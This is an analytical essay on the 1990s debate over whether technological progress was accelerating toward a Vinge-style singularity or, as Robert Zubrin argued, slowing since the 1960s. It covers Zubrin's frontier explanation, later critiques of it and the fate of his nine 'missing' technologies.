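# The Technological-Stagnation Argument Against Accelerating Progress and the Singularity in the Late 1990s

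## What the two sides claimed in the 1990s

The technological-stagnation argument is the claim that technological progress has been slowing since roughly the 1960s. People who make it want to rebut the acceleration thesis, the claim that progress has been speeding up and will continue to do so. Many also want to cast doubt on the "singularity", the upheaval that some writers expect once technology produces minds greatly superior to human ones.

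Both views were in print by the middle of the 1990s. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) called the acceleration of technological progress "the central feature of this century" in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay he wrote for a symposium that a NASA research centre sponsored in March of that year. Eighteen months later, the aerospace engineer Robert Zubrin (1994) compared thirty-year periods in *The Significance of the Martian Frontier* and argued that progress was slowing down. For both men, the pace of progress was a premise rather than the main subject. Vinge wanted to warn his audience about what would come after humanity, while Zubrin wanted people to settle Mars and saw the slowdown as a symptom of life without a frontier. This difference in purpose may be why they could contradict each other so flatly about recent history.

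### Vinge's argument

Vinge listed four ways technology might produce greater-than-human intelligence. Engineers might build a computer that is "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. A large computer network might "wake up" together with its users. A person and a machine might become so closely connected that the pair would count as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect. Vinge thought building on human minds would probably be much easier than creating a mind from nothing, since human minds already work.

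The first three routes depend largely on better computer hardware, which had improved along a very steady curve for decades. Vinge concluded, mostly from that curve, that superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that enthusiasts for artificial intelligence had been saying "within thirty years" for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

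Vinge began his argument with evolution. An animal species adapts to a new problem about as fast as natural selection can work, because it has to try out solutions in the world. Humans can simulate them mentally first, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that minds running such simulations much faster still would make the future as different from human history as humans are from the lower animals. These minds could also design more intelligent minds, with each round taking less time than the one before. He called the result "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control", and used the word "singularity" for the point at which existing models of the future become useless.

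Vinge's essay gives little evidence about technology as a whole. The only trend backed by measurements is the improvement in hardware. Vinge also offered symptoms to watch for, such as automation reaching higher-level jobs, and an impression from his own career that radical ideas, which once took decades to reach the wider culture, now seemed to need about eighteen months. He allowed that he might just be losing his imagination with age. Little of this would persuade a reader who doubted that the twentieth century had been a time of general acceleration. But the forecast depends less on general acceleration than the essay's opening sentence suggests. It requires that hardware keep improving and that somebody work out the software.

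Vinge also described the world he expected if he was wrong. Machines might be unable to think, as Roger Penrose and John Searle had argued. Or single neurons might do far more computing than most researchers believed, in which case the computers of the early 1990s fell short of the brain by as much as a factor of ten billion. Hardware performance would then begin to level off in the early 2000s, because people could not automate the increasingly complex design work. Such a world would have very powerful machines, and its inhabitants would probably think of it as a golden age, but it would also be "an end of progress". The molecular biologist Gunther Stent had predicted a similar future, but had named the development of transhuman intelligence as something that would upset his prediction. So the most prominent author on the acceleration side expected ordinary human progress to run down eventually,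 and saw superhuman intelligence as the way to avoid that outcome.

### Where the idea came from, and what others made of it

The idea of a runaway goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good, whom Vinge quoted at length. In 1965 Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one before the end of the twentieth century. Good took for granted that the design problem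 does not get harder faster than the designers get better, and he did not rely on any trend in technology at large.

A different idea had gone by the same name a little earlier. Stanislaw Ulam, recalling a conversation with John von Neumann, wrote of the "ever accelerating progress of technology", which seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race". In this version, accelerating progress itself leads to the singularity. Vinge thought von Neumann still had normal progress in mind. For Vinge, superhuman intelligence was the essence of the singularity, and without it there would only be a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbed.

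The Australian writer Damien Broderick stayed closer to von Neumann's version. His book *The Spike*, which SF Encyclopedia lists as published by Reed Australia in 1997, is named after the shape of an exponential curve on a graph of progress against time. In a 1998 comment, reprinted in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013), Broderick put the expected date at around 2050, or perhaps as early as 2020. He added that the curve steepens only later, so nobody should expect the Spike within the next decade. This describes an exponential fairly, but it also makes the thesis hard to test, because an unremarkable present is what one would expect if it were true. Broderick (2012) later described the pattern as a succession of S-shaped curves, each replacing the one before as it flattens out. On this view, a technology that has stopped improving,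 such as the airliner, does not count against the thesis as long as another has taken over.

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who had worked on machine reading, made the broadest claim. He proposed a "law of accelerating returns" in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and restated it in steps in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He argued that an evolutionary process uses the more capable methods from one stage to create the next, so each stage goes faster than the last and the rate of progress rises exponentially. He applied this first to living things and then to technology, which he regarded as a continuation of evolution. Kirkus Reviews summarised the mechanism in the 1999 book as follows: as order in a system increases, the interval between meaningful events shrinks. The review also reported his forecast that machines would match human memory and intelligence in about twenty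 years. Kurzweil expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, to give out by about 2020, and he relied on the law of accelerating returns to guarantee a successor technology.

That guarantee is only as good as the general law, and the data behind the law were narrower than its wording. In the *Singularity is Near* prologue (2005) Kurzweil recalled that during the 1990s he had gathered figures on the acceleration of "all information-related technologies", and that he had developed from them a theory about technology and evolution in general. Somebody who accepts every one of his computing figures can still doubt that medicine, transport or energy behaves in the same way. (His lists of milestone events, which do reach beyond computing, drew objections of their own.)

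### Level, rate and acceleration

Much of the disagreement depends on whether people mean the level of technology or its rate of progress. The level is how good technology is at a given date. The rate is how much the level rises in a given time, and progress accelerates when that rate goes up. Nobody has managed to measure all of technology with a single index, but suppose one existed and rose from 100 to 200 over forty years. Here are three ways it could do so, with the gain in each decade and the level reached in brackets.

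| Decade | Slowing progress | Steady progress | Accelerating progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | +40 (140) | +25 (125) | +10 (110) |
| Second | +30 (170) | +25 (150) | +20 (130) |
| Third | +20 (190) | +25 (175) | +30 (160) |
| Fourth | +10 (200) | +25 (200) | +40 (200) |

Technology doubles in every column of the table, with some improvement in every decade. The stagnation argument is that recent history looks like the column on slowing progress. A list of things invented since the 1960s shows only that the level of technology rose, which is also true when progress slows. Refuting the argument requires evidence that the gains did not shrink.

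An index that grows by a constant 19 per cent each decade also goes from 100 to about 200 in forty years, and its gains rise from 19 points in the first decade to about 32 in the last. That is acceleration by Kurzweil's definition, but an economist, who usually measures growth in per cent, would call it steady growth. The two measures can even conflict. If the index grows by 30 per cent in one decade and 25 per cent in the next, it goes from 100 to 130 and then to 162.5. The gain rises from 30 points to 32.5 while the growth rate falls, so two people could agree on every number and still disagree about whether progress had slowed.

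### The 1998 discussion

Robin Hanson, an economist then at Berkeley, thought that conversations about the singularity ranged too widely to examine anything properly. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* explains that he tried to fix this in 1998 by holding everyone to Vinge's version of the idea. He invited 34 people to comment, and 13 did. Vinge replied to them, and an open discussion ran from 6 to 20 September on the Extropians list, a mailing list for transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome human biological limits. Hanson had also invited four people who did not contribute written comments: Good; Stent, who had predicted an end to progress; and the economists Brad De Long and Hal Varian, who might have provided figures.

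The philosopher Nick Bostrom used his comment to sort out the vocabulary. He found at least three distinct things that people called "the singularity":

- Verticality: a point in time at which the speed of technological development becomes extremely great.
- Superintelligence: the creation of superhuman artificial intelligence.
- Unpredictability: a point in time beyond which people can predict nothing, except perhaps what they can deduce directly from physics.

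In the comment that Brin and colleagues reprinted, Bostrom wrote that Vinge seemed to believe in all three, but that it was unclear whether Vinge's definition included them all. Bostrom doubted unpredictability, which he thought had become a mental block. He also gave cases to show that the other two need not occur together. If engineers learned to build things molecule by molecule without help from a superintelligence, progress would be very fast by the standards of the day, but he expected no singularity because designing complex machines and medical instruments would still take an enormous amount of work. With superintelligence but no molecular manufacturing, there might still be a singularity.

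The stagnation argument challenges verticality, the claim that progress will become extremely fast. If the rate of progress has been falling for thirty years, extending the recent trend cannot produce an extremely high rate. The argument has no bearing on unpredictability. It counts against superintelligence only if the slowdown extends to whatever superhuman intelligence requires. But Vinge relied mostly on computer hardware, the field in which a slowdown was hardest to find in the 1990s.

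In his reply to Bostrom, Vinge described verticality as "just a plausible side effect" of creating superintelligence, and he told several commentators that he had never meant that anything would become infinite. Kurzweil and Broderick expected accelerating progress to lead to superhuman intelligence, while Vinge expected the steepest progress to begin once superhuman intelligence existed. A historical slowdown therefore weakens their forecast much more than his.

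Alexander Chislenko, another of the thirteen, criticized the forecasters' choice of evidence. He said they had plotted population growth until it slowed, then energy consumption until that slowed, then the expansion into space, and were now plotting computer memory and speed. He thought it was natural to pay most attention to whichever parameter was about to peak. Vinge granted the point but argued that hardware deserves special attention because powerful computers plausibly lead to superhuman intelligence, while a growing population or a larger energy supply does not.

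*15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998) includes an exchange on the list between Hanson and the programmer Hal Finney. Hanson pressed for a measure and suggested the growth rate of world output. He pointed out that computer processors had become vastly faster over the past century "without much increase in rates of progress". Finney answered that total computing power might still be too small to matter, but that it would exceed the brainpower of humanity in a few decades. He could therefore keep the forecast, but he also conceded that faster computers had not yet done much for progress in general. Hanson replied that even then output might double only every two years or so, and he was not sure that this was fast enough to be what Vinge had in mind.

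On 16 September, Vinge (1998) summarized his position in *Singularity* in two points. He wrote that superhuman intelligence is plausible "if our technical progress proceeds for another few years", and that once it exists, progress will be qualitatively harder for people to understand than past advances were. The first point depends only on progress continuing. Vinge then ranked the possible outcomes as if he were betting on them. He put a very sudden takeoff first and no singularity second, the latter because people never learn to manage the complexity of their own software.

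Hanson gave up at this point ("O.K. Uncle"). He complained that Vinge seemed to use "singularity" to mean only that big changes would come once there were superhumans, and that Vinge's dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast were not part of the concept.

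## Zubrin's comparison of thirty-year periods

Zubrin's comparison takes up little more than a paragraph of *The Significance of the Martian Frontier*. He expected its conclusion to seem outrageous because people so often called their own time an age of technological wonders. The Australian writer Russell Blackford (2001) disagreed with Zubrin but granted in *Re: technological acc3leration?*, a post to the Extropians list, that Zubrin had made the most compelling case for a slowdown.

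### The argument in steps

Set out as premises and a conclusion, Zubrin's reasoning runs like this:

1. Between 1903 and 1933 technology revolutionised the world. Cities got electricity, telephones and broadcast radio became common, talking films appeared, cars became practical, and aviation went from the Wright Flyer to the DC-3 airliner and the Hawker Hurricane fighter.
2. Between 1933 and 1963 the world changed again. This period brought colour television, communication satellites, interplanetary spacecraft, computers, antibiotics, scuba gear, nuclear power, the Atlas, Titan and Saturn rockets, the Boeing 727 and the SR-71 spy plane.
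3. Compared with these changes, the innovations from 1963 to 1994 are "insignificant".
4. If technology had kept to the trajectory of the previous sixty years, people in 1994 would have had videotelephones, solar-powered cars, maglev trains (which float on magnetic fields), fusion reactors, hypersonic intercontinental travel, regular passenger transport to orbit, undersea cities, open-sea mariculture (fish farming far from the coast), and settlements on the Moon and Mars. They had none of these.
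5. Therefore the rate of progress has been falling.

The word "insignificant" carries most of the weight. Zubrin grants that the level of technology rose after 1963 and claims that it rose by much less than in either of the earlier periods. But he never lists what did appear after 1963. Readers get two lists of things that arrived and one list of things that failed to arrive, and they have to fill in the innovations of 1963 to 1994 from memory before they can judge how significant those were. (Critics later did this for him, and also found fault with the dating and selection in his first two lists.)

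Zubrin offers the nine missing technologies as a measure of the shortfall, and some of them extend a clear trend. Aircraft went from the Wright Flyer to the SR-71, which flew at three times the speed of sound, in about sixty years. Someone in the 1960s might well have expected airliners to reach hypersonic speed, five times the speed of sound, by the 1990s. Other items extend no obvious trend. Undersea cities, for example, have no precursor on either list except perhaps scuba gear.

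Zubrin republished the essay in 1996 in the journal of the British Interplanetary Society and included the comparison in his book *The Case for Mars* the same year. The passage that Blackford quoted from the book differs from the 1994 version in a few places. The periods now run from 1906 to 1936, 1936 to 1966 and 1966 to 1996, which suits the DC-3 and the Hurricane better, since both first flew in 1935. Recent innovations now "seem" insignificant, where the 1994 version said they "are". "Regular passenger transportation to orbit" has become "reliable and inexpensive transportation to Earth orbit", which is an easier target because satellite launches would count. Zubrin's verdict is the same, as would be expected after a shift of only three years.

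### The frontier as the cause

Zubrin took his explanation from the historian Frederick Jackson Turner, who told the American Historical Association in 1893 that the frontier had formed the American character. Turner credited frontier life with giving Americans a "practical, inventive turn of mind" and described the open West as "a gate of escape from the bondage of the past". The census of 1890 had found that the settled area no longer had a continuous western edge, so Turner believed the frontier period of American history was over.

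Zubrin turned this into a theory of technological progress. In medieval Europe, he argued, all the resources and important positions were already taken, and the ruling institutions depended on nothing changing. New lands overseas let people escape those institutions and try things that the authorities at home would have stopped. Later, the American West drew workers away from the eastern states, leaving employers there permanently short of labour. This shortage gave employers a reason to develop labour-saving machinery and gave the country a reason to educate its workers.

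Once the frontier closed, both pressures disappeared. Zubrin thought Americans had stopped valuing each additional citizen and had come to see newcomers as a burden. Regulations multiplied, the power structure became more fixed, and people grew less willing to take risks. In such a society political controversy could hold up important technologies, as he said it had with nuclear power and biotechnology.

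A reader can accept Zubrin's comparison of periods without accepting his explanation or his forecast. If his lists are fair, they support the claim that technology improved less between 1963 and 1994 than in either of the two preceding periods, but they don't show why. Someone else might blame regulation alone, or the exhaustion of basic science, which members of the Extropians mailing list debated in 1998. Zubrin expected stagnation to deepen unless people opened a new frontier, and only his frontier thesis supports that forecast. Without it, the slowdown could be temporary and end when its cause does.

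Zubrin's own dates also pose a problem for the frontier thesis. The frontier closed in 1890, but the sixty years he treats as the standard for rapid progress began thirteen years later. His argument needs a delay of about seventy years between the frontier's closing and the slowdown, and he says only that Turner's worry was perhaps premature in Turner's own time. Larry Arnhart raises a similar problem in *Mars Isn't Turner's Frontier* (Darwinian Conservatism, 2024). Zubrin expects Martian farmers to rely on genetically engineered crops, but Americans developed those long after their frontier had closed.

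The delay would be shorter if the frontier closed later. The historian Walter Nugent (2020), in *Does Turner Still Live?*, points out that the frontier line had gone from the census map by 1890, but many unsettled places remained. He adds that settlers gained title to more homesteads between 1900 and 1920 than in the previous forty years. Even if the frontier lasted until 1920, the computers, antibiotics and nuclear reactors on Zubrin's second list all came after it.

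Zubrin's claim that innovation slowed is also in tension with his argument against Malthusians, who think that a growing population must outgrow fixed resources. He writes, "The more people, the faster the rate of innovation." World population grew by more than half between 1963 and 1994, so by this rule innovation should have sped up. Zubrin doesn't discuss whether the loss of the frontier was harmful enough to outweigh the effect of a larger population.

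### What historians and economists made of the mechanism

Most historians gave up Turner's thesis long before Zubrin used it. Their main objection is that Turner explained how a whole country developed by white settlers moving onto free land, when the land was neither free nor empty. Nugent notes that owning land and starting a working farm on it usually cost good money, and that Indians already lived there. Patricia Limerick, whose 1987 book set off much of the revision, called Turner "ethnocentric and nationalistic" in a passage that The American Prospect (2001) quotes. She complained that his story left women almost invisible and gave everyone except English-speaking white men a minor role at best.

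The comparison with other frontiers may matter more to Zubrin's argument. Darwinian Conservatism summarises a review of the criticism by the historian William Cronon, who noted that the frontiers of French Canada, the Spanish Southwest and South America were very different from the Anglo-American one. Within the United States, people in the West moved up in society at about the same rate as people in eastern cities. If open land were enough to produce an inventive and democratic society, it should have done so in more places. Cronon also wrote that the attacks on Turner had "left little of his argument intact". Zach and Kelly Weinersmith used that verdict against advocates of space settlement in the article excerpted as Bunk's *Space Isn't the Final Frontier*. But when Nugent asked a handful of eminent colleagues about the thesis, one of them, Paul Hutton, replied that he still firmly believed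 Turner was right.

Cronon thought that part of Turner's thesis could be saved. In 1954 the historian David Potter had argued that free land was only one form of American abundance, and that the frontiers of science, industry and technology had already taken over before the land ran out. Turner had eventually come to a similar view, professing faith in "new frontiers of unwon fields of science", according to The New York Review of Books. But this defence of Turner weakens Zubrin's argument, because a country that has frontiers in science does not need one on Mars.

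The labour-shortage step can stand without Turner. Economists call it the Habakkuk hypothesis, after H. J. Habakkuk, who argued in 1962 that scarce and expensive labour had led American manufacturers to mechanise faster than British ones. Daron Acemoglu (2010), in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*, worked out the conditions under which this should happen. Let *Y* be output, *L* the amount of labour and *θ* the level of technology, with all other inputs fixed. The marginal product of labour, ∂*Y*/∂*L*, is the extra output from a little more labour. Acemoglu's result depends on what better technology does to it:

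- If ∂²*Y*/∂*L*∂*θ* < 0, better technology lowers the marginal product of labour. He calls such technology strongly labour-saving, and a shortage of labour encourages it.
- If ∂²*Y*/∂*L*∂*θ* > 0, better technology raises the marginal product of labour. He calls such technology strongly labour-complementary, and a shortage of labour discourages it.

A reaping machine that replaces ten farmhands is worth most where farmhands are expensive, but a tool that makes every worker more productive is worth more when there are more workers to use it. High wages also reduce the profits firms would use to buy new equipment.

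Acemoglu thought that machinery in the late eighteenth and nineteenth centuries may well have been strongly labour-saving, as Habakkuk's account requires, but that this may no longer be true in industrialised economies. Most standard growth models assume the opposite, and he thought the long rise in wages made that assumption more plausible, though it did not prove it. Zubrin could therefore be right about America in 1850 without being able to explain what happened after 1963.

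The same analysis raises a question about the prediction in *The Case for Mars*, quoted in Wikipedia (2015), that a labour shortage will drive Martian civilisation towards technological and social advances. A colony of a few thousand people would have a strong reason to save labour, but it would also be a tiny market for any new machine. Zubrin's solution is for the colonists to sell their innovations to Earth, as Universe Today's *How Startups on Earth Could Blaze a Trail for Cities on Mars* reports. That would help with inventions that people on Earth also want.

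The blocked technologies are better evidence for an overgrown bureaucracy than for a missing frontier, though bureaucracy's role is also open to dispute. Knowledge Problem's *Social and Physical Theories of Technological Stagnation* discusses a book by Vaclav Smil that lists nuclear fission with the airship among innovations that never met their full potential, and few people would blame regulators for the airship's fate. Biotechnology did not stay blocked, since the first genetically modified food, a tomato, went on sale in the United States in the same year that Zubrin published his essay.

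### A slowdown that Mars could reverse

Zubrin blamed the lack of a frontier for the slowdown, as well as for the loss of cultural diversity, the decay of democracy, and a growing belief in fixed resources that he thought would end in tyranny and genocide. He used all of these to argue for settling Mars. That doesn't make the comparison wrong, but a slowdown that only Mars could cure helped his case, and three of his nine missing technologies are ways of flying very fast or living in space.

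Zubrin also thought there was still time, since progress, "while slowing, is still extant", and people still believed in it. He thought the United States already had the technology to send people to Mars and could launch a first mission within ten years, at a yearly cost of less than a fifth of NASA's budget. Settlers would then need new technology so badly that they would develop it for everyone. His main example was fusion. Mars has deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that can fuel fusion reactors, and its settlers would have no existing power industry to protect. On Earth, the money already invested in other forms of energy had let fusion research stagnate.

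Zubrin thought the opportunity would not last. If progress stopped for any length of time, society would "crystallize" into a static form and lose the ability to restart it. So he gave a reason to doubt that progress was accelerating in 1994, but he expected it to accelerate again if people went to Mars.

It is less clear that Mars would provide the escape Zubrin's theory calls for. He ruled out Antarctica and the sea floor because "the cops are too close", and wanted a place where colonists would be free of the old world's institutions. But The New Atlantis' *There Is a Planet B*, a review of his 2024 book, describes a settlement that will always depend on Earth's industrial economy, or at least will for a very long time. Colonists who rely on Earth for advanced equipment may remain subject to its institutions.

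### The nine missing technologies thirty years later

More than thirty years have passed since Zubrin drew up his list, as long as each of the periods he compared. This is roughly where the nine technologies stand in the mid-2020s:

| Missing in 1994, according to Zubrin | State in the mid-2020s |
|---|---|
| Videotelephones | In everyday use, mostly as software on phones and computers |
| Solar-powered cars | Prototypes and a handful of finished cars; battery cars that charge from the grid sell in the millions |
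| Maglev trains | One short high-speed line in Shanghai and several slower urban lines; Japan is building a long-distance line, years behind schedule |
| Fusion reactors | Experiments only; in 2022 one in California released more energy than its lasers had delivered to the fuel, but no reactor supplies a grid |
| Hypersonic intercontinental travel | None; even supersonic airline service ended when Concorde retired in 2003 |
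| Regular passenger transport to orbit | Capsules carry professional crews and a few private passengers, at very high prices |
| Undersea cities | None; a few small research habitats |
| Open-sea mariculture | Some large offshore fish farms, notably off Norway and China; most sea farming stays near the coast |
| Settlements on the Moon and Mars | None; nobody has landed on the Moon since 1972, and nobody has travelled to Mars |

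I would be generous to count more than one full arrival here.

Only video calls have become ordinary. Maglev trains, offshore fish farms and passenger flights to orbit exist on a small scale, and the other five are still missing. Maglev was not entirely missing even in 1994, because Birmingham Airport in England had been running a slow maglev shuttle for ten years.

In 2001 Blackford suggested that videotelephones had probably failed because nobody wanted them. He thought people liked the telephone partly because they could use it without making themselves presentable. That was a reasonable guess, but video calls became popular once they cost nothing extra on a device that people already owned. Zubrin was right to expect them, although they arrived through computing and the internet rather than as a new kind of telephone.

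How far transport to orbit has progressed depends on which version of the list one uses. The 1994 version lists regular passenger service, which has hardly begun. The 1996 version lists reliable and inexpensive transport, and there has been real progress toward that because reusable rockets have made launches much cheaper and more frequent. A review of Zubrin's 2019 book *The Case for Space* on the website Fourmilab describes how a fully reusable rocket could carry passengers between any two points on Earth in less than an hour, for no more than the price of a first-class air ticket. That would also provide the hypersonic travel on the list, but no such service exists.

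Slate Star Codex's *Promising The Moon* (2014) distinguishes technologies that have a profitable form at each step toward the goal from those that may need a deliberate effort like the Manhattan Project. This distinction sorts the nine fairly well. Video calls grew out of phones, cameras and internet connections that people were buying anyway, and offshore fish farms grew out of coastal ones. But nobody will buy electricity from a fusion reactor that uses more than it makes, or move into an undersea city that is only a tenth built. Many items on Zubrin's list for 1933 to 1963, such as the rockets, the spacecraft, nuclear power and the SR-71, came from government programmes that did not have to make a profit along the way. This gives some support to his complaint that political institutions had lost the ability to "carry off great projects", which is narrower than a claim that technological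 progress as a whole had declined.

Thirty more years rule out the objection that Zubrin was merely impatient. But he chose his nine examples in 1994, when he already knew that they had failed to appear, and every generation has probably been disappointed about something. A proper test would start from forecasts that people made in 1963, including the ones that came true, and compare their success rate with that of forecasts from 1933.

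The list also leaves out inventions that nobody expected. The Roots of Progress argues that people constantly turn to new frontiers, so it makes no sense to set aside the fields that advanced and call the rest stagnation. This is a good argument against treating the nine items as a sample of all technology. It goes too far if it means that the fastest-moving field can represent all technology, because then nobody could ever detect a slowdown.

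### Later restatements

Zubrin kept using the argument for decades. Afflictor reprints a version from the blog Next Big Future that keeps the 1994 wording and dates, so the period "from 1963 to the present" was by then longer than the two before it. It still lists videotelephones among the missing technologies, although people could already make video calls over the internet.

In a passage from *Entering Space* (2000) quoted in Centauri Dreams' *Technological Leaps in Perspective* (2011), Zubrin predicted that a civilisation spread across the solar system would progress "at a considerably faster rate" than the present one, because it would have more inventive minds and better communications. Like Vinge, he forecast acceleration, but he expected it to come from space settlement rather than superhuman intelligence. Darwinian Conservatism follows the frontier argument through *The Case for Space*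 and the 2021 edition of *The Case for Mars*, and notes that *The New World on Mars* (2024) again compares American and Martian labour shortages. In an interview, WPR's *How a colony on Mars would change everything on Earth*, Zubrin also repeated his warning about the belief that there isn't enough to go around, which he blamed for the disasters of the twentieth century.

According to Darwinian Conservatism, *The Case for Mars* inspired Elon Musk to found the rocket company SpaceX in 2002, with the aim of landing people on Mars in his lifetime. Universe Today reports that Zubrin credited the rise of SpaceX for his 2024 book covering so much more ground than the first one. He could fairly say that the mere prospect of a frontier had stimulated invention, but it had done so in a country that, by his account, had been without a frontier for more than a century.

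In 1994, Zubrin thought a first crewed mission to Mars could launch within ten years. In an interview for Space Café Podcast's *Navigating Our Interplanetary Ambitions*, he again said within ten years, or by 2032. Both times, he meant that engineers could do it if someone funded a full programme.

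## Objections to counting inventions

Russell Blackford first answered Zubrin in 1998, in his essay "Singularity Shadow" for the Australian magazine *Quadrant*. He restated his argument in his 2001 post to the Extropians list. After the journalist Gwynne Dyer published an article claiming that technological progress was decelerating, Blackford (2007) returned to the argument in *Is technological innovation decelerating?* He called this a "hoary question" and thought his answer from the 1990s was still basically right.

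In the 2001 post, Blackford called Zubrin's position arguable but complained that Zubrin tended to "fudge". He objected to how Zubrin dated inventions, to his preference for big machines, and to his assumptions about what should have existed by the 1990s.

### Invention dates and dates of use

Cars, electricity and the internal combustion engine all existed before 1906, but Zubrin credited them to the thirty years after that date. As Blackford pointed out, what happened in those years was that engineers improved these technologies and huge numbers of people began to use them. Zubrin treated computers differently. He put them in the period when engineers built the first ones, although the computers of the mid-1960s were primitive by later standards. If cars belong to the period in which they spread, then so do computers, and the years from 1966 to 1996 get the credit for digital technology.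 (Blackford made the same complaint about aircraft, but it applies only to the dates in Zubrin's book. The 1994 essay starts its first period in 1903, the year the Wright brothers flew.)

Zubrin's 1994 essay also puts three aircraft in the wrong period. The DC-3 and the Hurricane came two years too late for his first period, and the SR-71, which he credited to 1933–63, first flew in December 1964. Moving them would hardly change his comparison, though each mistake favours an earlier period at the expense of the next. The shifted periods in *The Case for Mars* fix all three errors.

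The choice of dating rule matters much more. Here are ten household technologies, each with three possible dates, some of which are approximate.

| Technology | First working version | First sale | In half of US households |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1876 | 1877 | 1946 |
| Electric light | 1879 | 1882 | about 1925 |
| Car | 1886 | 1888 | 1920s |
| Broadcast radio | 1906 | 1920 | 1931 |
| Television | 1926 | 1928 | 1954 |
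| Colour television | 1928 | 1954 | 1972 |
| Microwave oven | 1945 | 1947 | about 1986 |
| Computer | 1945 | 1951 | 2000 |
| Video recorder | 1956 | 1956 | about 1987 |
| Handheld mobile phone | 1973 | 1983 | about 2000 |

Sorting the ten into the periods of Zubrin's 1994 essay gives these totals:

| Dating rule | Before 1903 | 1903–33 | 1933–63 | 1963–94 | After 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First working version | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
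| First sale | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Half of US households | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

If inventions are dated by their first working versions, 1963–94 is the weakest of Zubrin's three periods and the other two tie. If they are dated by first sales, 1933–63 is clearly the strongest. If they are dated by household use, 1933–63 is the weakest and 1963–94 ties for strongest, so the slowdown disappears.

Zubrin mentioned six of these ten technologies, and none of the three rules puts all six in the same periods as he did. The household-use rule would move the telephone to the second period, colour television to the third, and the computer to after the comparison ends. Either of the other rules would move the telephone, electric light and the car to before 1903.

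Ten inventions prove nothing about technology as a whole. The list includes only products that eventually reached half of American households, so it omits failures and technologies that aren't household goods, such as antibiotics and jet engines. Individual entries are also debatable. Radio, for example, would date to the 1890s if Marconi's wireless telegraph counted as the first working version.

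The household rule also has a built-in delay. Between 1963 and 1994, Americans mostly filled their homes with things that engineers had first built before 1963, so a sharp slowdown in invention after 1963 would not have shown up in household use for decades. Blackford's objection therefore makes a good case that daily life kept changing in Zubrin's third period, but it doesn't show that people were inventing as much as before. Dating everything by invention removes the car and the electric light from 1903–33 but adds nothing to 1963–94. A believer in stagnation could accept that result and conclude that the peak came in the nineteenth century, as the physicist Jonathan Huebner did in 2005.

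### Big machines and hidden ones

Blackford thought Zubrin had a "fixation" with technologies that become part of the landscape, such as aircraft, spacecraft, cinema screens, reactors and lit-up cities. Zubrin did mention antibiotics, but he largely ignored technology inside homes, offices, vehicles and human bodies, where Blackford thought most technology was heading. Computers had become faster, smaller and almost ubiquitous without becoming a visible part of the landscape.

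His main example was the contraceptive pill, which American regulators approved in 1960. He compared its position at the start of Zubrin's last period with that of powered aircraft at the start of the first. He argued that the pill largely overturned Western sexual mores in the following decades, and he could not understand why writers about the future so often overlooked it. Arthur C. Clarke had predicted something like it in his early 1950s novel *Childhood's End*, but never discussed it in any edition of his book of forecasts, *Profiles of the Future*.

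The pill shows how hard it is to compare inventions by counting them. It is a small object that had large effects, but it counts as one item on a list of innovations, just as scuba gear does on Zubrin's.

Blackford, who worked in labour relations law, reported that job classifications and duties had become unrecognisable since the mid-1960s. This is direct evidence of change in how people worked, and it does not depend on a list of inventions. Showing whether the change was faster or slower than before would require a similar comparison between the 1930s and the 1960s.

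He also thought it realistic to expect "unprecedentedly powerful biotechnologies" between 1996 and 2026, and joked that Zubrin would not notice them until people began growing fins or extra limbs. That period is almost over. Laboratories have sequenced the human genome, billions of people have received messenger-RNA vaccines, and since 2023 doctors have been able to treat sickle-cell disease by editing a patient's genes. As he predicted, these technologies are powerful but have not changed how streets look. It is harder to judge whether they matter more than antibiotics and mass vaccination did in the mid-twentieth century, and his argument doesn't establish that they do.

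Zubrin gave electronics too little weight, but a preference for whatever is most visible can just as easily lead people to give it too much. According to ITIF (2019), a technology-policy institute in Washington, pundits who believe in exponential change often hold up their phones as evidence. ITIF described the smartphone as a big innovation but also as one more step in computing platforms that had been evolving for forty or fifty years, and noted that it can't cook a meal or look after an elderly parent. The British economist John Kay had made a similar point in the same year as Blackford's essay. In *The future is not what it used to be*, Kay (1998) looked back at forecasts from the 1960s and concluded that electronics was an extraordinary sector and had misled people into exaggerating how fast everything else was changing.

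### Expectations from the 1960s

Blackford argued that "technologies find their own uses" and that Zubrin's list of nine missing technologies reflects mid-1960s preconceptions about what the future should have been. His main example was the videotelephone. He said he would rather wait for a system that could send callers a computer-improved version of himself, and he found it unsurprising that engineers had put a higher priority on making phones smaller and connecting them to fax machines and the internet.

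Cars had also improved in ways Zubrin did not look for. Blackford remembered the cars of thirty years earlier as uncomfortable and unreliable, and although modern ones did not run on sunlight, he thought they showed "remarkable consideration for our needs". From such examples, he concluded that people had been directing technology towards comfort, convenience and control over their own bodies. Innovation had changed direction from the course Zubrin extrapolated, but had not necessarily slowed down.

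Blackford was right that an unfulfilled forecast may only show that tastes have changed, but each technology has to be examined separately. His explanation fits undersea cities, which hardly anyone has ever wanted to live in. Fusion is different because governments wanted a working power station and funded research for decades, but the problem was hard. Hypersonic airliners fall in between, since passengers would like to arrive sooner but few would pay what it costs.

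### Between deceleration and radical acceleration

In 2001 Blackford found powerful arguments for a massive acceleration in progress between 1610, when Galileo observed the moons of Jupiter, and the Moon landing of 1969. He did not claim that progress kept accelerating after 1969, only that Zubrin's argument "contains holes".

Blackford made his middle position explicit in 2007, describing himself as neither a "decelerationist" nor a "radical accelerationist". He saw little qualitative change in physically large things in developed countries since about the 1960s, since buildings, ships and planes were of much the same kind, but he saw impressive and continuing change in how smoothly technology fitted into people's lives.

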